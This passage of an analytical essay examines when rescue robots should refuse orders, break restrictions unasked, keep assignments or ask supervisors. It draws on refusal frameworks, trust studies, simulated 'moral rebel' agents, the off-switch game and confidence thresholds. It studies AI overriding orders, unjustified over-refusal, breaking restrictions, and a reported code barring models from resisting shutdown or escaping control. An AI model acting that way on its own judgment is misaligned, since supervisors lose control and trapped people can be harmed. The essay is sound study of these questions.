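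A short explanation is therefore worth the delay. A one-minute exchange loses 0.06 lives on average if there is no fire, and it saves 2 if there is a fire and the supervisor withdraws the order. Overall, the exchange saves more lives than it loses if it leads the supervisor to withdraw a mistaken order more than about 3% of the time.

Slavkovik and colleagues point out that anyone can build a machine that doesn't comply, by making it ignore its users. They call a refusal responsible only if the machine gives its reasons and people can overrule it in at least some situations. They draw on five tests that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed for a robot to run before accepting an order:

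1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now?
4. Does its role oblige it to?
5. Would the task violate any norm?

A robot may also depart from an order because it has something more important to do or because another machine is responsible for the task. In two of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a nurse robot doesn't fetch a glass of water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, and a cleaning robot leaves a spill because a different robot is due to clean that floor.

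Running every order through such tests would slow a robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three ways to decide which orders to question. Designers can list them in advance, such as any order given in an unsafe place. They can set thresholds that trigger a check, such as a low battery. Or the robot can question random orders at first and learn which kinds to question. Rescue robots nearly always work in unsafe places, so a list based on those would make them question nearly every order. Learning would take many bad orders, and in a fire any of them could kill someone. Thresholds seem to suit rescue robots best. For example, a robot could question any order to open a door that is above a set temperature.

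### Who can overrule the robot

Slavkovik and colleagues sort refusals by whether the user should be able to override them. The right-hand column applies each category to the door.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The robot's arm is broken |
| Danger to the user | Yes | The supervisor is beside the robot and accepts the risk |
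| Danger to others or the surroundings | No | There may be a fire behind the door |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | The floor may give way under the robot |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A tenant wants to keep strangers out |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another team has already searched the room |

A robot must know why someone put up the sign to tell which row applies. The condition "in an emergency" also needs a stricter meaning in rescue work because nearly every order comes during an emergency. Otherwise, a supervisor could always send the robot across a weak floor, even if it was the only machine able to reach survivors elsewhere.

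The third row is the hardest to accept. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that the people nearby can't consent to a risk the way the person giving the order can. They also warn that an operator may use an override to protect themselves while endangering others. This makes sense in a factory, where a worker shouldn't be able to make a robot arm swing through a space where colleagues stand.

In a rescue, however, people are often at risk whichever option the robot chooses. Opening the door endangers the four people on the stairs, and keeping it shut endangers the two behind it. None of them has agreed to the risk, so lack of consent can't settle the matter by itself. Supervisors also usually work from a distance, so almost every danger is to someone other than the supervisor. If nobody could override a refusal based on such a danger, the robot would have the final say on the most important decisions,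 even when its thermometer was faulty.

Slavkovik and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about when users may override a machine's refusal. In discussing the guide dog, they write that a person shouldn't be able to force a machine to do something that would seriously harm "the user or someone else", but their table lets users override a refusal that protects only themselves. They also say it isn't obvious whether people should keep the power to override a machine's judgment about safety.

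A better rule for rescue would take account of who is overriding the robot and why. An incident commander is responsible for the people on both sides of the door, while a frightened relative in the corridor is not. The commander may also be correcting the robot's information, for example because a crew has put out the fire, and the robot should then accept the correction. If the fire is not in dispute, the commander may still want the door open to save five people, even though two others would die. A fire service that follows Hutler and colleagues' principle of doing no harm would block that order, while one that puts total lives saved first would allow it.

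### Liability after an override

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a person who forces a machine to break a norm must understand that they are doing so and accept liability for it. The machine uses one channel to justify its refusal with a safety analysis, the norm at stake and the reason for it, or its other responsibilities. The person uses a second channel to prove that they have the authority to override the machine and to agree to be liable. If the objection is ethical or legal, the two should also have a structured dialogue in which the person can contest it.

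A rescue leaves little time to talk, so the robot's explanation might have to be as short as "door hot, four people on the stairs". The override also has to be secure, since anyone who stole a supervisor's login could force the robot to do something dangerous.

The proposal makes someone accountable for the decision, but it also gives supervisors a reason to accept bad refusals. Suppose the robot refuses to open the door, but the supervisor, who has better information, puts the chance of fire at 10%. Opening the door would gain 0.88 lives on average. But a supervisor who overrides the refusal has a 10% chance of being liable for deaths on the stairs, while one who accepts it faces no liability even if both people behind the door die.

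Fire services could reduce supervisors' bias against overrides by taking on the liability for those made in good faith, and by reviewing mistaken refusals as thoroughly as mistaken overrides. When a supervisor accepts liability on a screen, that can't settle what a court will later decide or help the people who get hurt. The step is best seen as a way to make supervisors stop and think, and to record who decided.

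### How people judge refusals

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) found that people viewed a robot favorably when it refused clearly dangerous orders. The 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, each read ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants read one of three responses to each order and rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

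| Robot's response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly | 6.20 |

Participants rated the offer of an alternative as the safest response and the expression of concern as the most empathic. The two refusals earned almost the same trust, so the wording seems to matter much less than whether the robot refuses. But the experiment didn't include a blunt "no", so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

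Every order in the experiment was clearly risky, so participants never rated a robot that refused a sensible order, which is the mistake a supervisor on the scene would worry about. The scenarios also involved crates and laboratories, and nobody in them was waiting for rescue. The results support letting robots refuse obviously dangerous orders, but they don't show that people would forgive a refusal that led to someone's death.

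Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulator to test when programs refuse.

| Program | Risky orders that led to harm | Refusals per run | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 70.2% | 0 | – |
| Refuses above a fixed level of estimated risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Learns by trial and error | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

The learning program almost eliminated harm, but it made about four unjustified refusals per run, compared with about one for the fixed rule. Unjustified refusals are more serious in a damaged building than in a warehouse, because they may leave a person behind rather than a crate on the floor.

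The learning programs also did worse in unfamiliar conditions. Four versions caused harm on fewer than 2% of risky orders with the kinds of simulated people they had trained on. With new kinds of people and added disturbances, this rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%. In another test, removing one version's ability to ask for clarification or propose alternatives raised its rate of harm from 1.7% to 5.0%. A robot that can only obey or refuse will probably make more mistakes than one that can also ask a question.

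### Leaving an assigned task

A robot sent to one victim may find another in a side room whom the coordinator didn't know about, and helping that person may take only a minute. But other people plan around the robot's assignment. The coordinator may have sent every other team elsewhere, so nobody else will reach the first victim if the robot turns aside. A robot that turns towards every new voice may also never reach anyone, like Winfield's robot that dithered between two people in danger.

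Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five ways of handling departures from orders in a simple simulated rescue. A vehicle on a grid must collect one assigned victim and take them to a safe place. It can carry two people and may come across other victims on the way. Some cells are hazard zones, and every move into one counts as a norm violation.

The "amoral" agent drives straight to the assigned victim, ignoring both hazard zones and other people. The "deontic" agent also helps only the assigned victim, but it replaces any move into a hazard zone with a permitted one. The other three agents may stop for someone else if doing so raises this score:

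U = 100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × people dead − hazard exposure − time

If s is the current situation and s′ is the situation after picking up the extra person, their conditions for stopping are:

| Agent | Condition for stopping to help someone else |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | U(s′) > U(s) |
| Utilitarian-deontic | The rescue is allowed, and U(s′) > U(s) |
| Dutiful | The rescue is allowed, the agent can still reach its assigned victim in time, and U(s′) > U(s) |

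A rescue is "allowed" if the extra person isn't in a hazard zone. The dutiful agent can make only one extra rescue per mission.

In the paper's example, the agent has orders to rescue John. Sheila is closer, and a third victim, Max, is waiting. The utilitarian agent drives through hazards to Sheila and misses the deadline for saving John. The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids the hazards on its way to Sheila but also fails to save John. The dutiful agent works out that John would die if it stopped for Sheila, so it rescues John first and then Max.

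The researchers ran all five agents on the same 1,000 random grids. Each grid measured 20 by 20 cells and contained five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. All the victims had a deadline of 45 time units, and the agents considered extra rescues only within five cells. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of the usual one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a violation. These are the results without the extra time:

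| Agent | Stops for others | Keeps out of hazard zones | Protects its assignment | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 people per mission, and the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 1.361. Over 1,000 missions, the dutiful agent saved 811 assigned victims and 729 others, while the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 507 assigned victims and 854 others. Because it stopped more freely, the utilitarian-deontic agent saved 125 more unassigned people but 304 fewer assigned ones.

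Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate part of moral reasoning, alongside counting benefits and obeying norms. Poor foresight can also explain their results. The agents calculate the score only up to the moment they pick up the extra person. Picking up someone four moves away adds 50 points and subtracts 4 for time, so the utilitarian agent stops. If John dies ten moves later, the agent loses 100 points that it did not count when it chose to stop.

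An agent that calculated the score to the end of the mission would have rescued John and Max even if it gave no weight to its assignment. So the dutiful agent's check may have helped mainly by making it look further ahead. The best reason for keeping an assignment is that other teams rely on it, but that reason did not apply in the simulation, which had only one vehicle.

A fairer test would include missions where keeping the commitment saves fewer people. The dutiful agent never gives up its assigned victim, however many others it could save instead. That is too rigid when the choice is between one person and several. Asking its supervisor to release it from the task would be better, but the simulated agents could not ask anyone anything.

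The choice was also easier than a real one because all the victims had the same deadline. In a real disaster, one victim might be bleeding heavily while another could safely wait an hour. A short stop could then matter much more to the person in the side room than to the assigned victim, or the other way round. To decide, the robot would depend on the kind of medical assessment that robots did badly in the first round of the DARPA Triage Challenge.

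### Breaking a restriction unasked

There is a case for letting a robot break a restriction on its own when the radio is dead, someone is dying and the danger behind the restriction seems to have passed. People may do this under the privilege of necessity. But a robot that opens a marked door imposes a risk on people who were relying on the door to stay shut, possibly before anyone can object.

In the simulation, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while none of the agents that avoided hazards completed more than about 81%. The perfect score is weak evidence for breaking restrictions, because it was inevitable. The longest possible trip across the grid is 38 moves, so an agent that drove straight to its victim always arrived within 45 time units.

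When crossing hazards took extra time, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at 81.3% and 81.2%. Obeying the restriction was often quicker, because driving through a zone added 20 time units and driving round it usually added no more than four moves. The utilitarian agent completed the fewest assigned rescues in this condition and committed the most violations.

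The 19% of assigned victims whom the dutiful agent failed to save were probably mostly inside hazard zones, which it never entered. Five randomly placed zones would cover about 18% of the grid after allowing for overlaps, which is close to the failure rate. The victims inside the zones were in the same position as the two people behind the marked door.

The simulation can't show whether the agent should have entered the zones to reach those 189 assigned victims, because no crossing harmed anyone else. In the condition without extra time, the restriction had no practical purpose, so breaking it was bound to look good. Suppose instead that each zone worked like the door, with a 0.3 chance that entering would kill two other people and save nobody. Entering to reach the 189 victims would then save about 132 of them and kill about 113 other people, a net gain of 19 lives. But the amoral agent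 also cuts through zones to reach people outside them. If those shortcuts carried the same risk, 32 of them would cancel the gain.

The researchers also didn't include a sixth agent that protects its assignment and stops for others but ignores the restriction on hazard zones. Comparing it with the dutiful agent would have shown how much that restriction alone reduced performance. A comparison with the amoral agent can't isolate this effect, because the amoral agent also passes by everyone it wasn't sent to save.

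The clearest cases for crossing are those a fire service could describe beforehand, such as a cool door, a dead radio and a voice calling for help. If the service writes these conditions into the robot's rules, as in the repaired rule D2, the robot can cross without disobeying anyone. If the service has considered such a case and decided against an exception, the robot has little reason to trust its own judgment over the service's.

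### Failing the task instead

Others think a machine should let its task fail rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft took this position in a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026 (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

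Microsoft's code for its AI models also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The code takes priority over users' preferences and particular tasks, and it forbids models to escape human control through deception, collusion or other means, according to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*. Microsoft released the code after a series of incidents in which AI agents went out of control.

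Under the same approach, a rescue robot could refuse an order that breaks a restriction but could not break one on its own initiative. The main advantage is that people can see when a task has failed. A supervisor who learns that the robot stopped at a marked door can respond, but may never find out if it opened the door and closed it again. A robot that can make its own exceptions may also make one whenever a restriction is inconvenient, as Alcaraz's speeding tram did.

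Failure is much more serious in a rescue than in most software. When an AI model fails to finish a report, its user can try again, but people behind a door may not have time for a second attempt. This objection to following orders is weaker if the robot reports the problem at once, because a person can then lift the restriction. It is strongest when the robot has no signal and nobody will learn of the failure until it returns.

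Respect for human control also limits which orders a robot may refuse. A robot may refuse to open a hot door because the supervisor can still find another way. But refusing an order to stop or withdraw would take control away from the supervisor, even if the robot predicted that it was about to save someone. The robot should report what it has found, make the situation safe if it can, for example by setting down a stretcher instead of dropping it, and then obey.

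### Robots at sea

War at sea is a harder case, because a ship may have no orders about the people it leaves in the water, or may even be ordered not to rescue them. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, worry that uncrewed vessels could make this duty meaningless. If the only vessel nearby has no means of helping, there may be no possible measures to take.

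They give four grounds for the duty. Anyone at sea may need rescue, and carrying one out is usually a small burden compared with the benefit to the people saved. Families need to know what happened to their relatives. The duty gives people in the water hope, whether or not help arrives in time. Finally, a shipwrecked enemy is a human being in need and no longer a fighter.

There are several arguments against applying the duty to rescue people to naval robots. Nobody expects a torpedo or a mine to rescue its victims. One can argue that a robot is also just a weapon, and that the duty belongs to the people fighting the war, who are free to use tools that can't rescue anyone. Rescue equipment may also make a robot slower or less reliable, and stopping to help may reveal its position.

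Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo is destroyed when it hits its target, while many naval robots remain nearby afterwards and can carry out complex tasks. Even if robots are only tools, the people who use them have a duty to rescue and need tools that let them fulfil it. The usual excuse for not attempting a rescue is also weaker, because a robot has no crew to endanger. Sparrow and colleagues therefore think a robot may have a stronger obligation to help than a crewed ship, because it is more expendable.

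On land, this argument supports sending a robot over a weak floor if only the robot is at risk, but not opening a door that is holding back a fire, because that would endanger people on the stairs, who are not expendable. Since Sparrow and colleagues place the duty mainly on designers and warring parties, their argument favours building robots for rescue and including rescue in the robots' orders. It does not imply that a robot should abandon its orders whenever it finds someone in need.

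An order not to rescue is more difficult. In 1942, the German admiral Karl Dönitz told his submarine commanders to stop rescuing survivors. He gave the order after Allied forces attacked a submarine that was helping people from the *Laconia*, a British steamer the Germans had sunk. A human captain could disobey such an order and pick people up, but a robot that always fails its task rather than break a rule would leave them in the water. Failing a task prevents the harm the task would cause, but not harm that comes from doing nothing.

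That is a drawback of requiring robots to obey. But a robot free to disobey orders against rescue could misjudge those orders, since a commander may be keeping ships away from a minefield or an enemy who is still firing. The Geneva duty applies only after an engagement and requires only what is reasonably possible. People can prevent part of the problem by refusing to build or deploy robots with orders to abandon survivors.

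Sparrow and colleagues write that a naval robot could report where survivors are, release life rafts, or take people on board. In 2017 they thought taking people on board was beyond the available technology and would suit only very large vessels. But in June 2026, a remotely piloted boat 24 feet long picked up two aviators off Oman.

The first two kinds of help often let a robot assist someone without abandoning its assignment. A robot in a damaged building could radio the location of a voice behind a marked door, or leave a two-way radio outside for the people inside to use if they can get out. It could do either without opening the door, and in less time than a full rescue would take.

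## When the robot should ask

A robot that has reported a voice behind a marked door can also ask its supervisor whether to open the door. Asking makes sense if the supervisor may have information that the robot lacks, such as whether a crew has already put out the fire, and if the answer could change what the robot does. But people could die while the robot waits for an answer.

In the door case, a robot that acts on its own estimate opens the door at once, which saves 0.24 lives on average. Suppose it asks instead, and the supervisor always knows whether there is a fire. The answer takes four minutes, so the possible gain shrinks by 20%, but the robot never opens the door on a fire:

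0.7 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.67 lives

Asking therefore saves an average of 0.43 more lives than opening at once. It saves 0.60 lives by avoiding fires and loses 0.17 through the delay.

Now suppose that the supervisor is right only 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fire. The robot then leaves a fifth of the safe doors shut and opens a fifth of the dangerous ones:

0.8 × 0.67 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.42 lives

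| Minutes until the answer | Supervisor always right | Supervisor right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Opening at once is worth 0.24, so asking is better only if the wait is shorter than about 14 minutes with the perfect supervisor or about 9 minutes with the other one.

If the answer takes four minutes, the supervisor must be right about 66% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. A robot that opened every such door would be right 70% of the time, but a supervisor who is wrong slightly more often can still be worth asking, because opening a door on a fire leads to more deaths than wrongly leaving one shut. These figures leave out the harm to anyone else who needs the supervisor's attention during those minutes.

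### Planning how long to wait

Adjustable autonomy is a machine's ability to vary how much it decides for itself, by passing decisions to people and sometimes taking them back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a general method for this after an early system failed. In 2000 their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings and find speakers. An early version of Friday asked its user whether they would make it to a meeting, then waited indefinitely for a reply while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

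The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday then mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't replied in time. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was following a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the machine should plan the whole sequence in advance, including what it will do if nobody answers. For the plan "ask, wait up to T minutes, then decide", the expected value is:

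EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + [Qᵣ(T) − W(T)] × ∫ᴛ^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the likelihood that the person answers at time t. Qₕ and Qᵣ are the expected quality of the person's decision and the robot's, and W is the loss caused by waiting. The formula adds up the value of every answer that could arrive in time, then adds the value of the robot's own decision, weighted by the chance that no answer comes. The robot can compare different values of T and choose the best.

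The robot should stop waiting and decide for itself once further waiting would, on average, do more harm than the person's better judgment would prevent. This happens when each extra minute of waiting is worse than the last, as it is with a room full of impatient people. But if every minute does the same harm and an answer is as likely in the next minute as it was in the last, then waiting still makes sense later if it made sense at the start.

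The door case is close to this. Each minute of delay reduces the average number of lives saved by 0.042, and a perfect supervisor's answer raises it by 0.60 compared with opening the door without one. If answers take less than about 14 minutes on average and are equally likely to come at any moment, the robot should keep waiting for one, however long it has already waited, rather than open the door.

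Opening the door also becomes a worse idea as time passes, because the gain shrinks while the danger to the stairs stays the same. After four minutes, opening it would save only 0.07 lives on balance, and after about six it would do more harm than good. If nobody has answered by then, the robot should leave the door shut, even if it initially favoured opening it, unless it has learned something new. A rule such as "if nobody answers within ten minutes, go ahead" would make the robot open the door when it should leave it shut.

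In practice, a long silence also makes it more likely that the message never arrived. Suppose the perfect supervisor always answers after exactly four minutes if the message gets through, and the robot opens the door if it has no answer by then. Asking is then better than opening the door immediately as long as the message has at least a 28% chance of arriving, so it can be worth asking even over a poor radio link.

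Friday could also give its user longer to reply, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. A rescue robot can't postpone a fire, but it can reduce the harm from a mistake. If it used its loudspeaker to move people off the stairs while it waited, and this cut the expected loss from 2 lives to 0.5, opening the door after four minutes would be worth 0.52 lives even without an answer, which is more than the less reliable supervisor's answer is worth.

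The later version of Friday worked well enough for daily use. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and these bans worked much like hard limits. This is good evidence that the method is practical in an office, where a bad decision wastes time but endangers no one. Scerri and colleagues could also observe how quickly people replied, which was about five minutes at a desk and an hour on a handheld device. A fire service would have to measure reply times in drills, and replies during a real disaster may well be slower.

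### The off-switch game

So far, the robot has followed its supervisor's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a human, U. It can act immediately without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

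A rational human who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting then gains:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) )

The first term is the average benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting without asking. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the two. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. For the door, ignoring the delay, the terms are 0.84 and 0.60, so asking gains 0.60 lives, as in the earlier calculation.

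If the robot is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots as uncertain as the evidence warrants. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one isn't much use. A rescue robot that put the chance of fire at 0.01 when it was really 0.3 would calculate almost no benefit from asking.

The result assumes that the robot and the human have the same goal, the game has only one decision, asking has no drawbacks, and the human is close to rational. If the human often chooses badly, a robot that is confident about U may do better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also model an adult who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This seems optimistic for rescue work,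 since a commander with an outdated report can be badly wrong about the most dangerous door in the building.

The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision, but if each knows something the other doesn't, the best plan may be to split the decisions.

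In the paper's example, an assistant helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer's version | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then tell from being asked that the code is new.

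Similarly, if a rescue robot asks only about warm doors, a supervisor who knows this could tell from the question that the door is warm. It would be simpler for the robot to send its temperature reading. Garber and colleagues show that if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. But this result also assumes that waiting for an answer has no downside, and in the door case each minute of waiting does.

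### What should trigger a question

Before each decision, a robot could calculate the value of asking, but it would need good estimates of its own errors, the supervisor's errors and the delay. Simpler designs use a trigger, a preset condition that makes the robot ask. According to Scerri and colleagues, some earlier systems handed over a decision when they were very uncertain, others when a mistake could do serious harm, and others when they couldn't make the decision themselves. For a rescue robot, the obvious candidates for triggers are low confidence, serious consequences if it is wrong, irreversible harm and any conflict between rules.

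| Situation | Low confidence | High cost of error | Irreversible harm | Rule conflict | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 0.43 lives |
| The same door with a 0.05 chance of fire | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it loses 0.13 lives |
| An unmarked door with a 0.3 chance of fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 0.43 lives |
| Two unsearched rooms that look equally promising | Yes | No | No | No | Usually not |

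The figures are calculated for a supervisor who is always right and answers in four minutes. None of the four triggers leads to the right choice in all four rows. Low confidence makes the robot ask which of two similar rooms to search first, when it could pick one itself. The other three make it ask unnecessarily about a door that very probably has no fire behind it, and the rule-conflict trigger also fails to make it ask about the unmarked door. The robot would make the right choice in all four rows if it asked only when its confidence was low and a mistake would be serious.

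The confidence level below which the robot should ask depends on how reliable the supervisor is. With the perfect supervisor, the robot should ask about the door whenever the chance of fire is above about 0.11. With the supervisor who is right 80% of the time, it should ask only when the chance is between about 0.21 and 0.66. Below that range, the robot should open the door without asking. Above it, the robot should leave the door shut without asking, because the supervisor might wrongly tell it to go ahead.

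Irreversibility is a natural reason for the robot to ask a human first, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available among the factors that today's AI agents should consider before handing over control. In a rescue, however, doing nothing can be just as irreversible. Opening a door may let smoke onto the stairs, but leaving it closed may keep someone trapped in a burning room. A robot that asks only before irreversible *actions* would check before opening the door but not before driving away from it.

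A different kind of argument for asking about every rule conflict starts from *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, in which Gros, Tessier and Pichevin hold that ethical reasoning begins where rules conflict or where there is no rule. In their example, a soldier has orders not to hurt civilians and to neutralise anyone who is armed, and then meets an armed civilian. If a robot can follow rules but can't reason about ethics, a person should step in at that point. A person may also have the authority to lift a restriction, which a robot doesn't gain by being confident in its decision.

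Rescue robots constantly face minor conflicts between rules. A robot told to search quickly and to avoid damaging furniture could ask about every overturned chair. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how oversight rules for drone swarms become on-screen prompts and thresholds that an operator has to confirm. If there are too many of these, supervisors may start approving everything. It would be more sensible for a robot to ask only about conflicts that put people at risk or involve a restriction it has no authority to lift, unless an existing exception covers the case.

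### Setting a confidence threshold

A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low needs a threshold for what counts as low. Language models make this threshold harder to set because they can give wrong answers with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for deciding how far to trust a model based on its past mistakes.

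Their robot turns each decision into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. To set the threshold for these scores, the researchers first run the model on test cases whose right answers they know.

Suppose there are 19 test cases and the target is 90% success. For each case, the designers subtract the model's confidence in the right answer from 1, so a higher score means a worse prediction. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If that score is 0.8, the robot must consider every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

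The robot acts if only one option has a confidence above 0.2, and otherwise it asks its supervisor. At the door, if its confidence were 0.55 for opening, 0.35 for leaving and 0.10 for everything else, it would show the supervisor both opening and leaving. If its confidence were 0.85 for opening and 0.10 for leaving, it would open the door.

If new situations resemble the test cases, then at least 90% of the time the right option will be among those that pass. If the supervisor then always picks correctly, the robot succeeds at least that often. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because if the model is often confidently wrong in the test cases, the threshold drops, more options pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 test cases, and their robots needed 10–24% less help than robots using other methods. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on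 whole sequences, because one step affects the next. The newer *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does the same.

This guarantee is an average, so a robot can meet it and still make the mistakes that matter most. If 20 of 400 doors had a fire behind them, a robot that confidently opened all 400 would be right 95% of the time. It would meet a 90% target without ever asking a human, but it would open all 20 doors with fires behind them. Designers could set a separate target for those doors, but they would need many examples of them. They would also have to make a moral choice about how many such mistakes to accept.

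According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), the guarantee also doesn't strictly hold once the surroundings, the operator's behaviour, the hardware or the sensors change. Disasters change all of these, so a threshold set in a training building could be badly wrong in a smoke-filled one, and the robot's confidence scores might not show it.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold by whether the robot finishes its whole task. A robot arm estimates how far its next movement is from what an expert would do, and asks the expert to take over if the difference exceeds the threshold. The researchers try a range of thresholds on the same practice tasks and count the failures with each. They keep only the thresholds with so few failures that luck is an unlikely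 explanation, then choose the one that needs the least help. In simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that never asks.

The same test shows how much practice a rescue robot would need. Suppose a fire service compares ten thresholds and wants to be 95% sure that the robot fails no more than 10% of the time. With 100 practice missions, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most twice. For a failure rate of no more than 1%, the robot would need 528 missions without a failure. A fire service could run that many missions in simulation, but hardly in real burning buildings.

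### The CAIRN drones

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a design for swarms of search drones that use language models to interpret unfamiliar objects, such as a dropped backpack, and change their search accordingly. Because the models can be wrong, each decision must pass a series of checks that can trigger a request for human input.

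One check measures entropy, or how uncertain the robot is. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For the door, with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.88. With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.47. Entropy is the same whether the 0.9 refers to fire or to no fire, so it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

A cost-benefit test covers part of that gap by comparing what a plan should achieve with what it would sacrifice. A drone may be sure that a backpack belongs to a missing hiker and still have a better use for its last ten minutes of battery. At the door, opening would come out ahead on this test by 0.24 lives.

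CAIRN then has three software advocates examine the plan, one each for safety, ethics and regulation. If they disagree, a human decides. At the door, the safety advocate might oppose the plan because of the people on the stairs, and the regulation advocate because of the sign, while the ethics advocate might support it because of the two people inside. The supervisor would receive the reasons on each side along with the question, which is more useful than a request for permission alone.

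Disagreement among the three advocates is a reasonable sign that a decision is hard, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is easy. If all three rely on the same mistaken report that the fire is out, they will all approve. Mistaken agreement is more likely if the same language model plays all three roles, because they will share its blind spots.

All of this happens within a safety envelope, a set of hard limits on what the drone may physically do. These include geofences, virtual boundaries that the drone's software won't let it cross. But Cleland-Huang and colleagues also give flight into prohibited airspace as an example of something a human may approve. The two seem hard to reconcile at first, because a geofence around that airspace would either keep the drone out despite the supervisor's approval, or open on approval and so not be much of a hard limit.

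One option is to use geofences only for boundaries that nobody may cross during a mission, such as the edge of an airport, and leave other airspace rules to the advocates and the supervisor. A better option is to let an authorised person redraw the fence. It would still be a hard limit, because the robot couldn't move it by its own reasoning. The supervisor would first need permission from whoever controls the airspace, such as the FAA in the United States. The new boundary should apply only to the permitted area and time, and the old one should return automatically afterwards, even if the radio has failed.

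The CAIRN article includes a simulation but reports no results for the advocates, so it doesn't show how often they would disagree, or whether they would disagree about the right decisions. The same team measured a related system in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025). In that system, a language model examines a clue and proposes where to search next. A separate program estimates where the missing person could have walked, given the terrain and the time elapsed, then approves the plan, sends it to an operator or rejects it.

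| Location of the clue | Approved | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
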